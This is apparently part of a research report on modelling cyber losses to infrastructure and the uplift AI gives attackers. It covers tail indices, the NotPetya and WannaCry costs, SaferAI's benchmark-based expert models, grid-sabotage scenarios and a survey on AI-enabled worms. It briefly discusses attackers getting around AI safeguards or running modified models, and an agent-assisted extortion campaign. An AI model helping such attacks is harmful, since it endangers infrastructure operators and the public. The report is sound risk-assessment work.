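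Failed attempts are hard to count because victims may not notice them and have little reason to disclose them. Successful attacks on infrastructure are easier to see, so λ is better known than the number of attempts or their chance of success. Two events a year could come from 40 attempts with a 5% chance of success or from 400 attempts with a 0.5% chance, and the baseline curve would be the same. But an analyst who takes 400 attempts from network logs and a 5% success rate from investigated break-ins would get 20 events a year, ten times too many.

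### How large the losses are

For the cost of each event, the illustration uses a Pareto distribution, which is a common choice when a few losses are far larger than the rest. It has a minimum, here $10 million, and a tail index, α, here 1.5. The probability that a loss is greater than x is

(x / $10 million)^−α.

Multiplying by the event rate gives the baseline curve:

F(x) = 2 × (x / $10 million)^−1.5.

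At $1 billion, x is 100 times the minimum. Since 100^1.5 is 1,000, one event in 1,000 exceeds $1 billion, and F is 2/1,000 = 0.002 per year. Each tenfold increase in the loss divides the frequency by about 32.

| Loss greater than (illustration) | Events per year | Once in about |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2 | 6 months |
| $100 million | 0.063 | 16 years |
| $1 billion | 0.002 | 500 years |
| $10 billion | 0.00006 | 16,000 years |

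Half of the events cost less than $16 million, but rare large losses raise the mean loss to $30 million, which is α/(α − 1) times the minimum. With two events a year, the mean annual loss is $60 million.

These calculations assume that all losses come from the same distribution and are independent of each other and of the number of attacks. Awiszus and colleagues doubt that cyber losses meet these conditions. They cite research that found a positive link between the frequency and severity of hacking breaches. A plausible reason is that firms with poor security suffer more attacks and lose more in each one. Averaging over operators with strong and weak security could therefore underestimate total losses.

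The Pareto shape is also an assumption. Researchers have also fitted the sizes of data breaches with log-normal distributions, whose tails eventually fall faster than any Pareto tail. A Pareto and a log-normal distribution can fit the recorded losses about equally well and still differ greatly at losses larger than any on record. Many analysts fit one distribution to ordinary losses and another to losses above some threshold, so that thousands of small incidents don't determine the shape of the tail. The $10 million minimum in the illustration has a similar effect because it excludes small incidents.

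### Why the tail index matters more than the event rate

If attackers make 80 attempts a year instead of 40, F(x) doubles at every loss size. Changing α affects large losses much more than small ones, because lowering α by d multiplies F(x) by (x / $10 million)^d. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.4 raises F(x) by 26% at $100 million, 58% at $1 billion and 100% at $10 billion, where it has the same effect as doubling the number of attempts.

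Lowering α to 1 raises the frequency at $1 billion tenfold, from 0.002 to 0.02. A higher event rate would produce the same increase only if attackers made 400 attempts a year or succeeded half the time.

The tail index, α, is also hard to measure. Even ten years of perfect records from the illustrative world, with 20 events, would leave a statistical error of about 22% in both the event rate and α. That error hardly matters for the event rate, because the frequencies on the curve differ by factors of thousands. But for α it means a range from about 1.16 to 1.84, and the frequency of losses above $10 billion differs by a factor of 100 between the two ends of that range.

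### What the published fits imply

Published estimates of α for cyber losses are much lower than 1.5. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects results for several kinds of loss:

| Kind of loss | Tail index, α |
|---|---|
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Operational losses of banks, in eight lines of business | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Marine losses of a French insurer | About 0.9 |
| Major damage insurance, default values in a Swiss solvency test | Mostly 1 to 2 |

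The running illustration looks very different with a value from the middle of the cyber range:

| Tail index (illustration, λ = 2) | Above $100 million | Above $1 billion | Above $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | 0.063 per year | 0.002 | 0.00006 |
| α = 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| α = 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.022 |

With α = 0.65, a loss above $10 billion happens about once in 45 years instead of once in 16,000.

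When α is 1 or less, the mean loss is infinite. Each loss is still finite, but the average of the recorded losses never settles down, because sooner or later a new loss is large enough to move it. Real losses can't have an infinite mean, since the world economy is finite, so analysts who need a mean have to assume a maximum loss per event. The table shows the mean annual loss in the illustration under such a maximum.

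| Tail index (illustration, λ = 2) | Maximum of $100 billion | Maximum of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | $60 million | $60 million |
| α = 1 | $204 million | $250 million |
| α = 0.65 | $1.4 billion | $3.2 billion |

The maximum loss has almost no effect on the mean when α = 1.5. When α = 0.65, raising the maximum from $100 billion to $1 trillion more than doubles the mean, although no event near that size has ever happened. The expected annual loss then depends mostly on a guess about the largest possible loss.

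Two papers give reasons not to apply the cyber range directly to infrastructure. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) reports the same range but notes that even if a model with an infinite mean fits best, nobody can be certain that real losses follow it. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analysed complaints filed with the French Gendarmerie, a national police force, and found instead that the expected loss was finite, which for a Pareto tail means that α is above 1. The complaints probably cover a different mix of victims and crimes from the data behind the lower values of α, so both results could be right.

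Neither result comes from a study of infrastructure. Awiszus and colleagues note that most research on the severity of cyber losses has concerned data breaches, because public databases exist for these. Part of the evidence for the low range comes from the operational losses of individual firms, while the illustration uses the total loss from a campaign. A campaign can also produce a very large total by hitting many firms at once. The value of 1.5 keeps the arithmetic simple and the mean finite, but it is more optimistic than most published fits.

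### WannaCry, NotPetya and the $10 billion loss

The largest cyber losses with reasonably careful estimates come from WannaCry and NotPetya, two malware outbreaks in 2017. Both were worms, which spread from computer to computer without further help from the attacker, and both appeared within a few months of a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, puts the cost of WannaCry at about $1 billion and that of NotPetya at about $10 billion.

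For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up $1.8 billion in reported losses at eight large firms and then compared the firms' customers with similar companies unaffected by the attack. The customers' profits fell by about $7.3 billion, bringing the total to $9.1 billion. This could be too high, because rival companies may have gained some of the lost business, or too low, because it leaves out Ukraine, where three quarters of the infections occurred. A cruder estimate, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the cost to his country, is only $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti give a plausible range of $3 billion to $10 billion for NotPetya and $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry.

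Both attacks could have been much worse. WannaCry contained a kill switch, which a researcher activated after about seven hours, and NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage without these limits in several ways. If WannaCry had kept doubling every 1.2 hours for another eight hours, it would have infected 24 million computers and cost about $210 billion. Its spread would have been slower than that, because defenders would have started disconnecting their systems and the worm would have begun to run out of new targets. Lloyd's, the insurance market, put the cost of scenarios with tens of millions of infected computers at between $85 billion and $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $100 billion for the worst case in 2017. They add that better security since then would make such a worm harder to build today.

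Whether these worms belong on a curve for infrastructure depends on how infrastructure is defined. They damaged data, not power lines or pipelines. Halstead and Righetti's study excludes attacks with physical effects, such as those on Ukraine's grid. However, NotPetya hit the shipping company Maersk and many Ukrainian hospitals, and the US government counts transport and health care as critical infrastructure.

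If the illustration included such events, its curve would fit them poorly. With α = 1.5, the curve gives only about a 0.1% chance of at least one loss above $10 billion in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025. If NotPetya cost only $3 billion, the chance of a loss that large is still just 0.7%. The chance of a loss above $10 billion rises to about 3% with α = 1 and 32% with α = 0.65. An analyst who started with 90% confidence in α = 1.5 and 10% in α = 1 would have to raise their confidence in α = 1 to 77% after a single $10 billion loss.

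One event can make very low frequencies implausible, even though it can't determine the frequency precisely. One loss in 17 years is compatible with true rates from about 0.003 to 0.28 per year (90% interval). Even the bottom of this range is nearly 50 times the illustrative rate at $10 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because NotPetya attracts attention for its size, but that hardly explains a gap this large.

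Instead of changing α, it makes more sense to give worms their own curve and add it to the curve for attacks on infrastructure, because worms have different makers, targets and ways of spreading. Halstead and Righetti count two data-damaging worms since 2009 that each cost at least $1 billion, or about 13% a year if the rate was constant. If this is added to the illustrative 0.2% a year, worms would account for more than 98% of the total frequency at $1 billion. The 13% is itself very uncertain because it is based on only two events, both of which depended on the same leak.

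The running illustration uses the narrow definition, which excludes worms, so its frequency at $10 billion doesn't cover every cyberattack that could cost that much. Past attacks on power, fuel and water don't confirm the low figure, because even if α were 0.65, there would be a 68% chance of seeing no loss above $10 billion in 17 years.

### What the records leave out

Most estimates of losses from older attacks are less reliable than those for NotPetya. At one US congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the damage from the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One source puts the damage from the 1999 Melissa worm at more than $1 billion, while the worm's creator admitted to more than $80 million in a plea agreement. According to Halstead and Righetti, many of the largest early figures came from mi2g, a security company that did not publish its method and was accused by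 critics of inflating its numbers to attract customers. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if estimates from before 2005 were too high by a factor of ten or more.

Johansmeyer's history of cyber catastrophes is unsuitable for fitting a tail, because he chose the higher figure where sources disagreed. That choice suits his argument, which is that cyber risk is smaller than many people claim even on the high estimates. If every loss were too high by the same factor, α would not change, but if only the largest losses are inflated, α comes out too low and catastrophes look more frequent than they are.

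Missing events cause errors in the other direction. In a survey of US organisations from the early 2000s, a fifth of respondents said they did not report all intrusions to the police. If companies hide small losses more often than large ones, λ comes out too low, and so does α, because large losses make up too much of the record. Raising the minimum loss helps, since a $100 million shutdown is hard to conceal, but it leaves fewer events to analyse.

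Even a perfect record of dollar losses would miss some of the harm. Ukraine's finance minister put the cost of NotPetya to his country at 0.5% of national output, or about $560 million. This is a small part of the global total, but incomes in Ukraine were 10 to 20 times lower than in the other affected countries, and losing $100 hurts a poor household far more than a rich one. Halstead and Righetti suggest that Ukraine may have suffered most of the real harm.

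Deaths and injuries are harder still to put on the same scale. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* recognises that attacks on infrastructure may kill people, but it measures all harm in dollars for simplicity. An analyst could assign a dollar value to each death. At $10 million per life, an attack on a water supply that killed 50 people would add $500 million to the loss. This keeps all the harm on one curve, but it hides a moral judgement in the dollar total. It is better to draw a second curve with deaths on the horizontal axis, using the same definition of an event and the same event rate, λ. That rate then has to include attacks that kill people but cause less than $10 million in losses, which the dollar curve leaves out.

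## How do published models estimate what AI adds?

Analysts estimate uplift by asking how each part of the baseline would change if attackers had a capable AI system. Halstead and Righetti point out that few researchers have published such estimates for cyberattacks. In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published estimates for nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Two of the nine are attacks on power grids, so the work is close to the running illustration. But the paper mainly estimates average annual harm rather than a risk curve.

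### Nine kinds of attack, four factors

SaferAI sorted attacks by attacker, target and method, and dropped combinations that were unrealistic or would gain little from AI. It graded attackers by "operational capacity" (OC), a scale from the research institute RAND that runs from OC1 (amateur attempts) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states). The last column shows whether expected annual harm was above or below the baseline when attackers had the best AI available in October 2025.

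| Attacker | Target | Attack | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, an amateur with up to $1,000 | Small firms, regional banks | Emails that redirect payments | Higher (largest rise) |
| OC2, one to three people with about $10,000 | Small organisations with sensitive data | Data theft with bought passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Password theft for resale | Higher |
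| OC3, about ten professionals with $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| OC3 | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| OC3 | Large firms | Ransomware | Lower |
| OC4, a leading cyber institution | Regional power utility | Sabotage | Higher |
| OC4 | Large multi-state power utility | Sabotage | Higher |
| OC5, a top state unit | Defence contractor | Espionage | Lower |

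Every scenario uses the same formula:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, SaferAI divides it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 goals, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. SaferAI treats each step as either working or failing, and multiplies the steps' chances of success as in the baseline illustration. Some steps offer several techniques. If an attacker can try two independent techniques with chances of 30% and 40%, and needs only one to work, the step's chance of success is 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 58%.

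In SaferAI's baseline estimate for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million in ransom and recovery. This comes to 128 successful attacks and $102 million of harm a year. As a check, SaferAI calculated that each ten-member group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, which it considers plausible.

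### From a benchmark score to a risk factor

AI companies already test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. SaferAI wanted to turn the scores into estimates of harm, so it reviewed two dozen cyber benchmarks and chose two. Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from bug bounty programmes, in which companies reward people who report flaws.

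SaferAI ranks the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty. For Cybench, it uses the fastest human team's time on each task. BountyBench has no comparable record, so SaferAI combined four rankings by language models and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the result. SaferAI then uses the hardest task a system can solve to represent its overall ability. For example, the experts estimate how many groups will attack small firms each year if an AI system can solve a given task and every easier one.

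Real AI systems don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result that SaferAI knew of came from OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, which solved five tasks. SaferAI had ranked these 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, with 1st being the easiest. It added these ranks to get 113, then added ranks from the easiest task upwards, stopping at the 14th because 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 and adding 15 would exceed 113. SaferAI therefore treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although Codex had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones.

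The human experts considered only five BountyBench tasks, so SaferAI had to match Codex to one of these. SaferAI chose a task that it ranks 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, the task is too hard by SaferAI's own rule, and the human experts' estimates for the AI of October 2025 may be too high for the factors that depend on BountyBench.

Some links between tasks and factors are also weak. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, so SaferAI ties the size of ransom payments to Cybench, whose cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an attacker can encrypt files. Many of the human experts found it hard to generalise from the benchmark to whether victims would pay.

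### Human experts and simulated ones

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked only on ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. This has ten uncertain factors, and there were five tasks for each benchmark, so every expert had to make 50 judgements. For each one, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth was between them. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and made a second round of estimates.

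The experts often discussed how criminals organise themselves. Some doubted that AI would bring in many new ransomware groups, because the main barrier is not technical. For example, LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from its partners. Other experts thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code that anyone can download, though they might struggle to make their threats credible without a known name.

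The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no obvious upper limit. A few answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a value of about a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every task.

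Nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates, so for the other eight SaferAI replaced the human experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompts described five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence, and the model answered as each of them. One human expert then looked through the answers for implausible values.

SaferAI could compare the simulated experts with human experts on only one scenario, the only one with both kinds of estimate. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if two factors are each 70% lower, the result is about 11 times lower. In some comparisons, the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

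Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because one model wrote all five sets of answers. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task, even though the prompt specified that the AI system could also solve the easier tasks.

### From estimates to a distribution

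SaferAI fits a smooth distribution to each expert's range. It uses a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, for probabilities and a PERT distribution for quantities. A PERT distribution has a lower limit a, a most likely value m and an upper limit b, and its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. A program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get one figure for expected annual harm. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a distribution of expected annual harm.

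Using one expert at a time preserves each expert's overall view of AI. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles all four factors and another thinks it changes none of them. The first expects 16 times the baseline harm and the second expects no change, for an average of 8.5 times the baseline. If the program mixed the two experts' answers, each factor would rise by 50% on average, and the average harm would be 1.5⁴, or about 5, times the baseline.

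### How much harm AI adds in the models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lists the factors for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. The table below compares the baseline with the simulated experts' most likely values for the AI of October 2025 and for an AI system that can solve the hardest tasks SaferAI used.

| Factor | Baseline | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
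|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that attack | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance of moving to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Chance of encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

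Most of these increases are modest, but multiplied together they give about 2.3 times the baseline harm for the AI of October 2025 and 5.4 times for the more capable system. SaferAI's own uplift figures compare the means of whole distributions, so they may differ from these products. The distributions are very wide. The simulated experts' 90% range for expected annual harm is $9 million to $1.7 billion with the AI of October 2025 and $30 million to $2.9 billion with the more capable system.

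Expected harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of October 2025, and rose significantly further with AI that solves the hardest tasks. No single factor drove the increase in every scenario.

The two decreases, for espionage and for ransomware against large firms, may be due more to the method than to AI. SaferAI explains that the simulated experts often wrote that current AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the mean even if the best guess rises. For example, if the baseline number of attackers has a lower limit of 2, a most likely value of 10 and an upper limit of 100, the PERT mean is about 24. A simulated expert who thinks AI will attract more attackers might raise the most likely value to 12 but set limits of 6 and 18. The mean then falls to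 12, which halves the expected harm. Narrower ranges could also hide some of the uplift in the other scenarios.

SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions and considers them more suitable for comparing risks and identifying the direction of change.

### Two attacks on power grids

The two infrastructure scenarios describe similar attacks on utilities of very different sizes.

| | Smaller utility | Larger utility |
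|---|---|---|
| Customers | About 500,000 | 7 to 9 million |
| Power lines | 25,000 km | More than 230,000 km |
| Annual revenue | $1–2 billion | $20–25 billion |
| Customers who lose power | Tens of thousands | About 1 million |
| Extent of the outage | Several counties, for hours or days | Three grid regions, with 3–5 gigawatts of demand lost |

In both scenarios, the attackers use an unknown flaw in remote-access equipment to get into the office network. They gain administrator rights, cross into the systems that control the grid, and open circuit breakers. In the larger attack, they open breakers at about 30 substations at once. In SaferAI's descriptions, both groups prepare for a future crisis and want to damage public confidence without provoking full retaliation. Only the group attacking the larger utility aims to cause billions of dollars in direct losses.

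These descriptions allow a rough comparison with the illustrative curve. At $10 per customer per hour, the figure assumed earlier for the Ukrainian outage of 2015, cutting off 50,000 customers costs $12 million a day, just above the illustration's $10 million minimum. Cutting off a million customers costs $240 million a day, so the outage would have to last a little over four days to cost $1 billion. The hourly cost is probably higher in the United States, but the length of the outage still largely determines where the attack falls on the curve.

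Expected harm rose in both scenarios with the AI of October 2025. For the larger utility, however, the simulated experts consistently wrote that AI at this level could not yet help meaningfully with sophisticated exploits. They expected real help from a system that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. With such a system, the number of attackers targeting large utilities grew relative to the number targeting small ones, which could mean that AI brings larger targets within reach. But successful attacks increased less against large utilities than against small ones.

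All of these estimates come from simulated experts. For ransomware, the simulated experts estimated lower quantities than the humans did. If the humans were closer to the truth and the same gap exists here, the models understate how much AI increases the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. SaferAI shows the infrastructure results only in graphs, without a table of factor values like the one for ransomware, so other analysts can't easily use them in their own models.

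### Why a mean is not a risk curve

SaferAI's distributions show epistemic uncertainty about the mean annual harm, but not how losses vary from one attack to the next.

A high average annual harm can come from many small events, as in the ransomware scenario. Its baseline harm is $102 million a year, more than the $60 million in the running illustration. But that harm comes from 128 attacks that cost about $0.8 million each, so the scenario adds almost nothing to a curve that starts at $10 million.

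Large losses can be common or rare even when the number of events and the mean loss stay the same. The next table compares two invented severity distributions, each with two events a year and a mean loss of $30 million per event. The first is the Pareto distribution from the baseline illustration. In the second, 99 events out of 100 cost $10 million and the other costs $2.01 billion.

| (Illustration) | Pareto, α = 1.5 | Small losses and a rare disaster |
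|---|---|---|
| Mean annual loss | $60 million | $60 million |
| Losses above $100 million | 0.063 per year | 0.02 per year |
| Losses above $1 billion | 0.002 per year | 0.02 per year |
| Losses above $10 billion | 0.00006 per year | None |

Losses above $1 billion happen once in 500 years in the first column and once in 50 years in the second. An expert who estimated only the mean annual loss would give the same answer in both cases.

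The mean annual loss, M, sets an upper limit on the curve. If losses greater than x happen F(x) times a year, they cost at least x × F(x) a year on average. That can't be more than M, so F(x) can't exceed M/x. With M = $60 million, losses above $1 billion can't happen more than 0.06 times a year, or about once in 17 years. The mean doesn't set a lower limit. If there are two events a year on average, half costing $20 million and half $40 million, the mean annual loss is still $60 million, but no event costs more than $40 million.

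The distinction also affects how people can describe the results. SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), gives two examples of claims the method could support: a probability that annual damage will exceed some amount, and a degree of confidence that *expected* annual damage will exceed it. Only the second matches what the cyber models calculate. In the right-hand column of the table, the expected annual loss is certain to be above $50 million, but the actual loss exceeds that in only about one year in 28.

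SaferAI recognises this problem in a paragraph on tail risk, noting that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail and that experts struggle to allow for extreme events when they estimate a mean. It suggests modelling the tail separately and adds that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount.

The simulation already contains much of the information needed for a curve. Each draw has a number of attackers, a number of attempts and a chance of success, which multiply to give an event rate, λ. To complete the curve, experts would also have to estimate how damage varies among successful attacks. They could estimate what share of these attacks would cost more than $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, both with and without AI, and say how uncertain they are about each share. Multiplying the λ from one draw by one set of shares would give points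 on one curve, and repeating this for every draw would give a family of curves.

An analyst could save the experts this work by assuming a Pareto distribution and calculating the tail index from the mean. With a $10 million minimum and a mean loss of m, α = m/(m − $10 million). Raising the mean from $30 million to $50 million lowers α from 1.5 to 1.25 and makes losses above $1 billion about three times as frequent. But the formula always gives an α above 1, so it doesn't work for an expert who accepts the published range for cyber losses.

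The annual mean is still a sensible measure for some risks. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from GovAI, points out that cybercrime does cumulative harm through many separate incidents, while AI companies' safety frameworks typically focus on single events that cause large-scale harm. A mean describes 128 ransomware attacks of similar size quite well, but it poorly describes a grid failure that may not happen for decades.

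### What the models assume

In replies to comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI calls the independence of the factors a limiting assumption. A commenter had asked whether attacks would increase sharply if they became very profitable, and whether defenders would improve their security if they were losing a lot of money. Sampling one expert at a time links the factors through that expert's opinion of AI, but it doesn't make attackers respond to profits or defenders respond to losses.

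The models also leave out new defences. SaferAI argues that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. This is plausible for the first year or two, but over a longer period, leaving out defences could make the estimates too high, especially for flaws that defenders can find and fix with the same AI systems.

Another assumption is that attackers have full access to an AI system's capabilities, either because they can get around its safeguards or because they run a modified model themselves. SaferAI suggests adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets this access. The factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds, because AI companies' safeguards don't reduce the baseline harm. For example, if access triples the harm each attacker causes and half of the attackers get it, total harm doubles.

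SaferAI has not validated the uplift estimates against incidents. Murray and colleagues explain that there is very little data on harm directly linked to AI. They also say a prediction would fail if, for example, a forecast tenfold rise in damage had no visible effect on annual losses.

Individual cases are hard to interpret. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to attack 17 organisations in a single month. In SaferAI's baseline, a ten-person ransomware group succeeds about 13 times a year. But the criminal was running a different kind of extortion campaign, and one prominent case doesn't show how many similar attempts failed.

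### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

AI companies set thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards. Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the companies' cyber thresholds and found that most describe capabilities. OpenAI's "Critical" level, for example, covers a model that can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Meta instead starts from outcomes such as large-scale fraud. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative and better supported by evidence, and they propose using Bayesian networks for this purpose.

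A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show which quantities depend on which. SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks, used mainly in one direction, to estimate harm from a benchmark score. SaferAI acknowledges that they can't answer some other questions, such as how success at one step changes the chance of success at another. Jackson and colleagues want networks that combine benchmark scores, the results of simulated attacks and information about real threats, and that analysts update as evidence arrives.

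Updating on test results would let analysts learn about the risk without waiting for a real attack. In an invented example, analysts give a 20% probability to the view that intruders in a utility's office network can usually reach its control equipment with the help of AI. They then test an AI system on a replica of such a network. They give it a 60% chance of reaching the equipment if the view is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. If the system succeeds, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of the view from 20% to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.16) = 43%. The result depends on how closely the replica resembles a real utility.

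Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach by breaking AI-assisted phishing down into measurable variables. They don't propose a definitive threshold. Their networks could use more kinds of evidence than SaferAI's, but SaferAI has done more to produce numerical estimates. The debate over thresholds still draws on those estimates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which covers cyberattacks, biological risks and automated AI research, cites both SaferAI papers.

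Murray and colleagues cite a quantitative threshold from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. This limits the frequency of events above a given severity, x, so it is one point on a risk curve. An estimate of mean annual harm, M, can show that a risk meets such a limit if the ceiling on that frequency, M/x, is low enough, but it can't show that a risk exceeds the limit.

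Rodriguez and colleagues, as described by Murray and colleagues, drew on more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks. They looked for steps that take at least 10% of an attacker's resources and measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps. This helps identify where AI matters most, but a saving in resources doesn't translate directly into a number of attacks per year. Wisakanto and colleagues instead place each scenario in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, each spanning orders of magnitude. Their estimates are much coarser than SaferAI's, but they keep frequent small losses separate from rare large ones, so an analyst could turn them into a rough risk curve.

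## What do experts say when asked directly about very large losses?

SaferAI asked its experts about the steps of an attack and its average cost, but not how likely a very large loss is. Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of experts and forecasters that question in their GovAI study of computer worms. They also asked about the separate parts of the risk, so the study allows a rough comparison of the two approaches.

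### The threat and the two conditions

The study covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of computers, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. Halstead and Righetti argue that the hardest part of making one is the exploit, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw. A worm on that scale probably needs what they call an elite exploit, which works on more than ten million computers, gives the attacker extensive control, and doesn't require the victim to click on anything. Individual hackers often released worms before 2005 but lost the ability as security improved. If AI restored that ability, the exploits would be available to many people with less to lose than a government.

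According to Halstead and Righetti, attacks on power grids require a much broader set of skills than worms do, so AI that removed this one obstacle would probably increase the risk from worms more than the risk from grid attacks. Their results therefore don't change the running illustration, which excludes worms.

Respondents considered two conditions. In the first, AI makes no further progress. In the second, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits by working alone full time for three months. By default, anyone can download the AI model, and it has no safeguards.

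Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts replied. In a second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts replied. Respondents received a short version of the study without its estimates and did not discuss their answers with each other. The organisers recruited experts they could easily reach, some of whom had also commented on drafts. With so few experts, one unusual answer can move their median a long way.

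### Building the estimate from parts

The decomposed model has five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that the attackers are able to launch a damaging worm by the chance that at least one of them would be willing. If the results for the five classes are p₁ to p₅, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

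The model then multiplies this chance by the damage from one attack. Halstead and Righetti used their own range for the damage, $1 billion to $150 billion, and did not ask respondents about it.

The median expert gave the most capable states a 94% chance of being able to develop the exploit, a 98% chance of being able to do the other work, and a 35% chance of being willing. Multiplying these gives 32%. The table shows the same calculation for each class, assuming no further AI progress. These products are only a rough guide, because a product of medians can differ from the median of the products.

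| Class of attacker | Study's authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyist | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Individual professional hacker | 0.01% | About 0% | 0.03% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
| State team of 100 | 1.3% | 8% | 12% |
| State team of 1,000 | 2.9% | 32% | 5% |
| At least one attack in a year | 4% | 38% | 26% |

Experts and superforecasters give fairly similar totals for different reasons. Most of the risk in the experts' estimates comes from the strongest states, which the superforecasters consider unlikely to want such an attack. The superforecasters worry much more about teams of ten, a class that includes criminal gangs. Both totals are well above the historical rate of about 13% a year for worms that cost at least $1 billion.

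In the model, the new AI capability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. The 90% intervals span one to two orders of magnitude. Halstead and Righetti estimated damage only from the first attack because it could inspire copycats or frighten companies into improving their security, and they did not know how to model these reactions.

The AI estimate may be too low because the model simplifies by treating everyone in a class as equally able, even though the condition is that a quarter of the hackers gain a skill and the rest do not. Suppose 25% of professional hackers can develop the exploit, 8% of those can do the other work, and there is an 85% chance that at least one hacker in the whole class is willing. Multiplying these gives 1.7%. But if ability varies from person to person and is independent of willingness, 2% of the hackers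 are able, and the chance that at least one of *them* is willing is 1 − 0.15^0.02 = 3.7%, about twice as high. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better.

### Asking for the total

In the first wave, respondents also gave the probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Under the AI condition, the median expert's answer rose by a factor of 3.5 to 41%, and the median superforecaster's tripled to 15%. These increases imply answers of about 12% and 5% without further AI progress.

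The 41% assumes that the AI capability exists and is freely available, so it is not a forecast for 2026. An expert who gave that condition a 10% chance, and accepted the 41% if it held and the 12% if it didn't, would have an overall forecast of 0.1 × 41% + 0.9 × 12% = 15%. The median respondents expected the capability around 2030, which now looks late given newer models.

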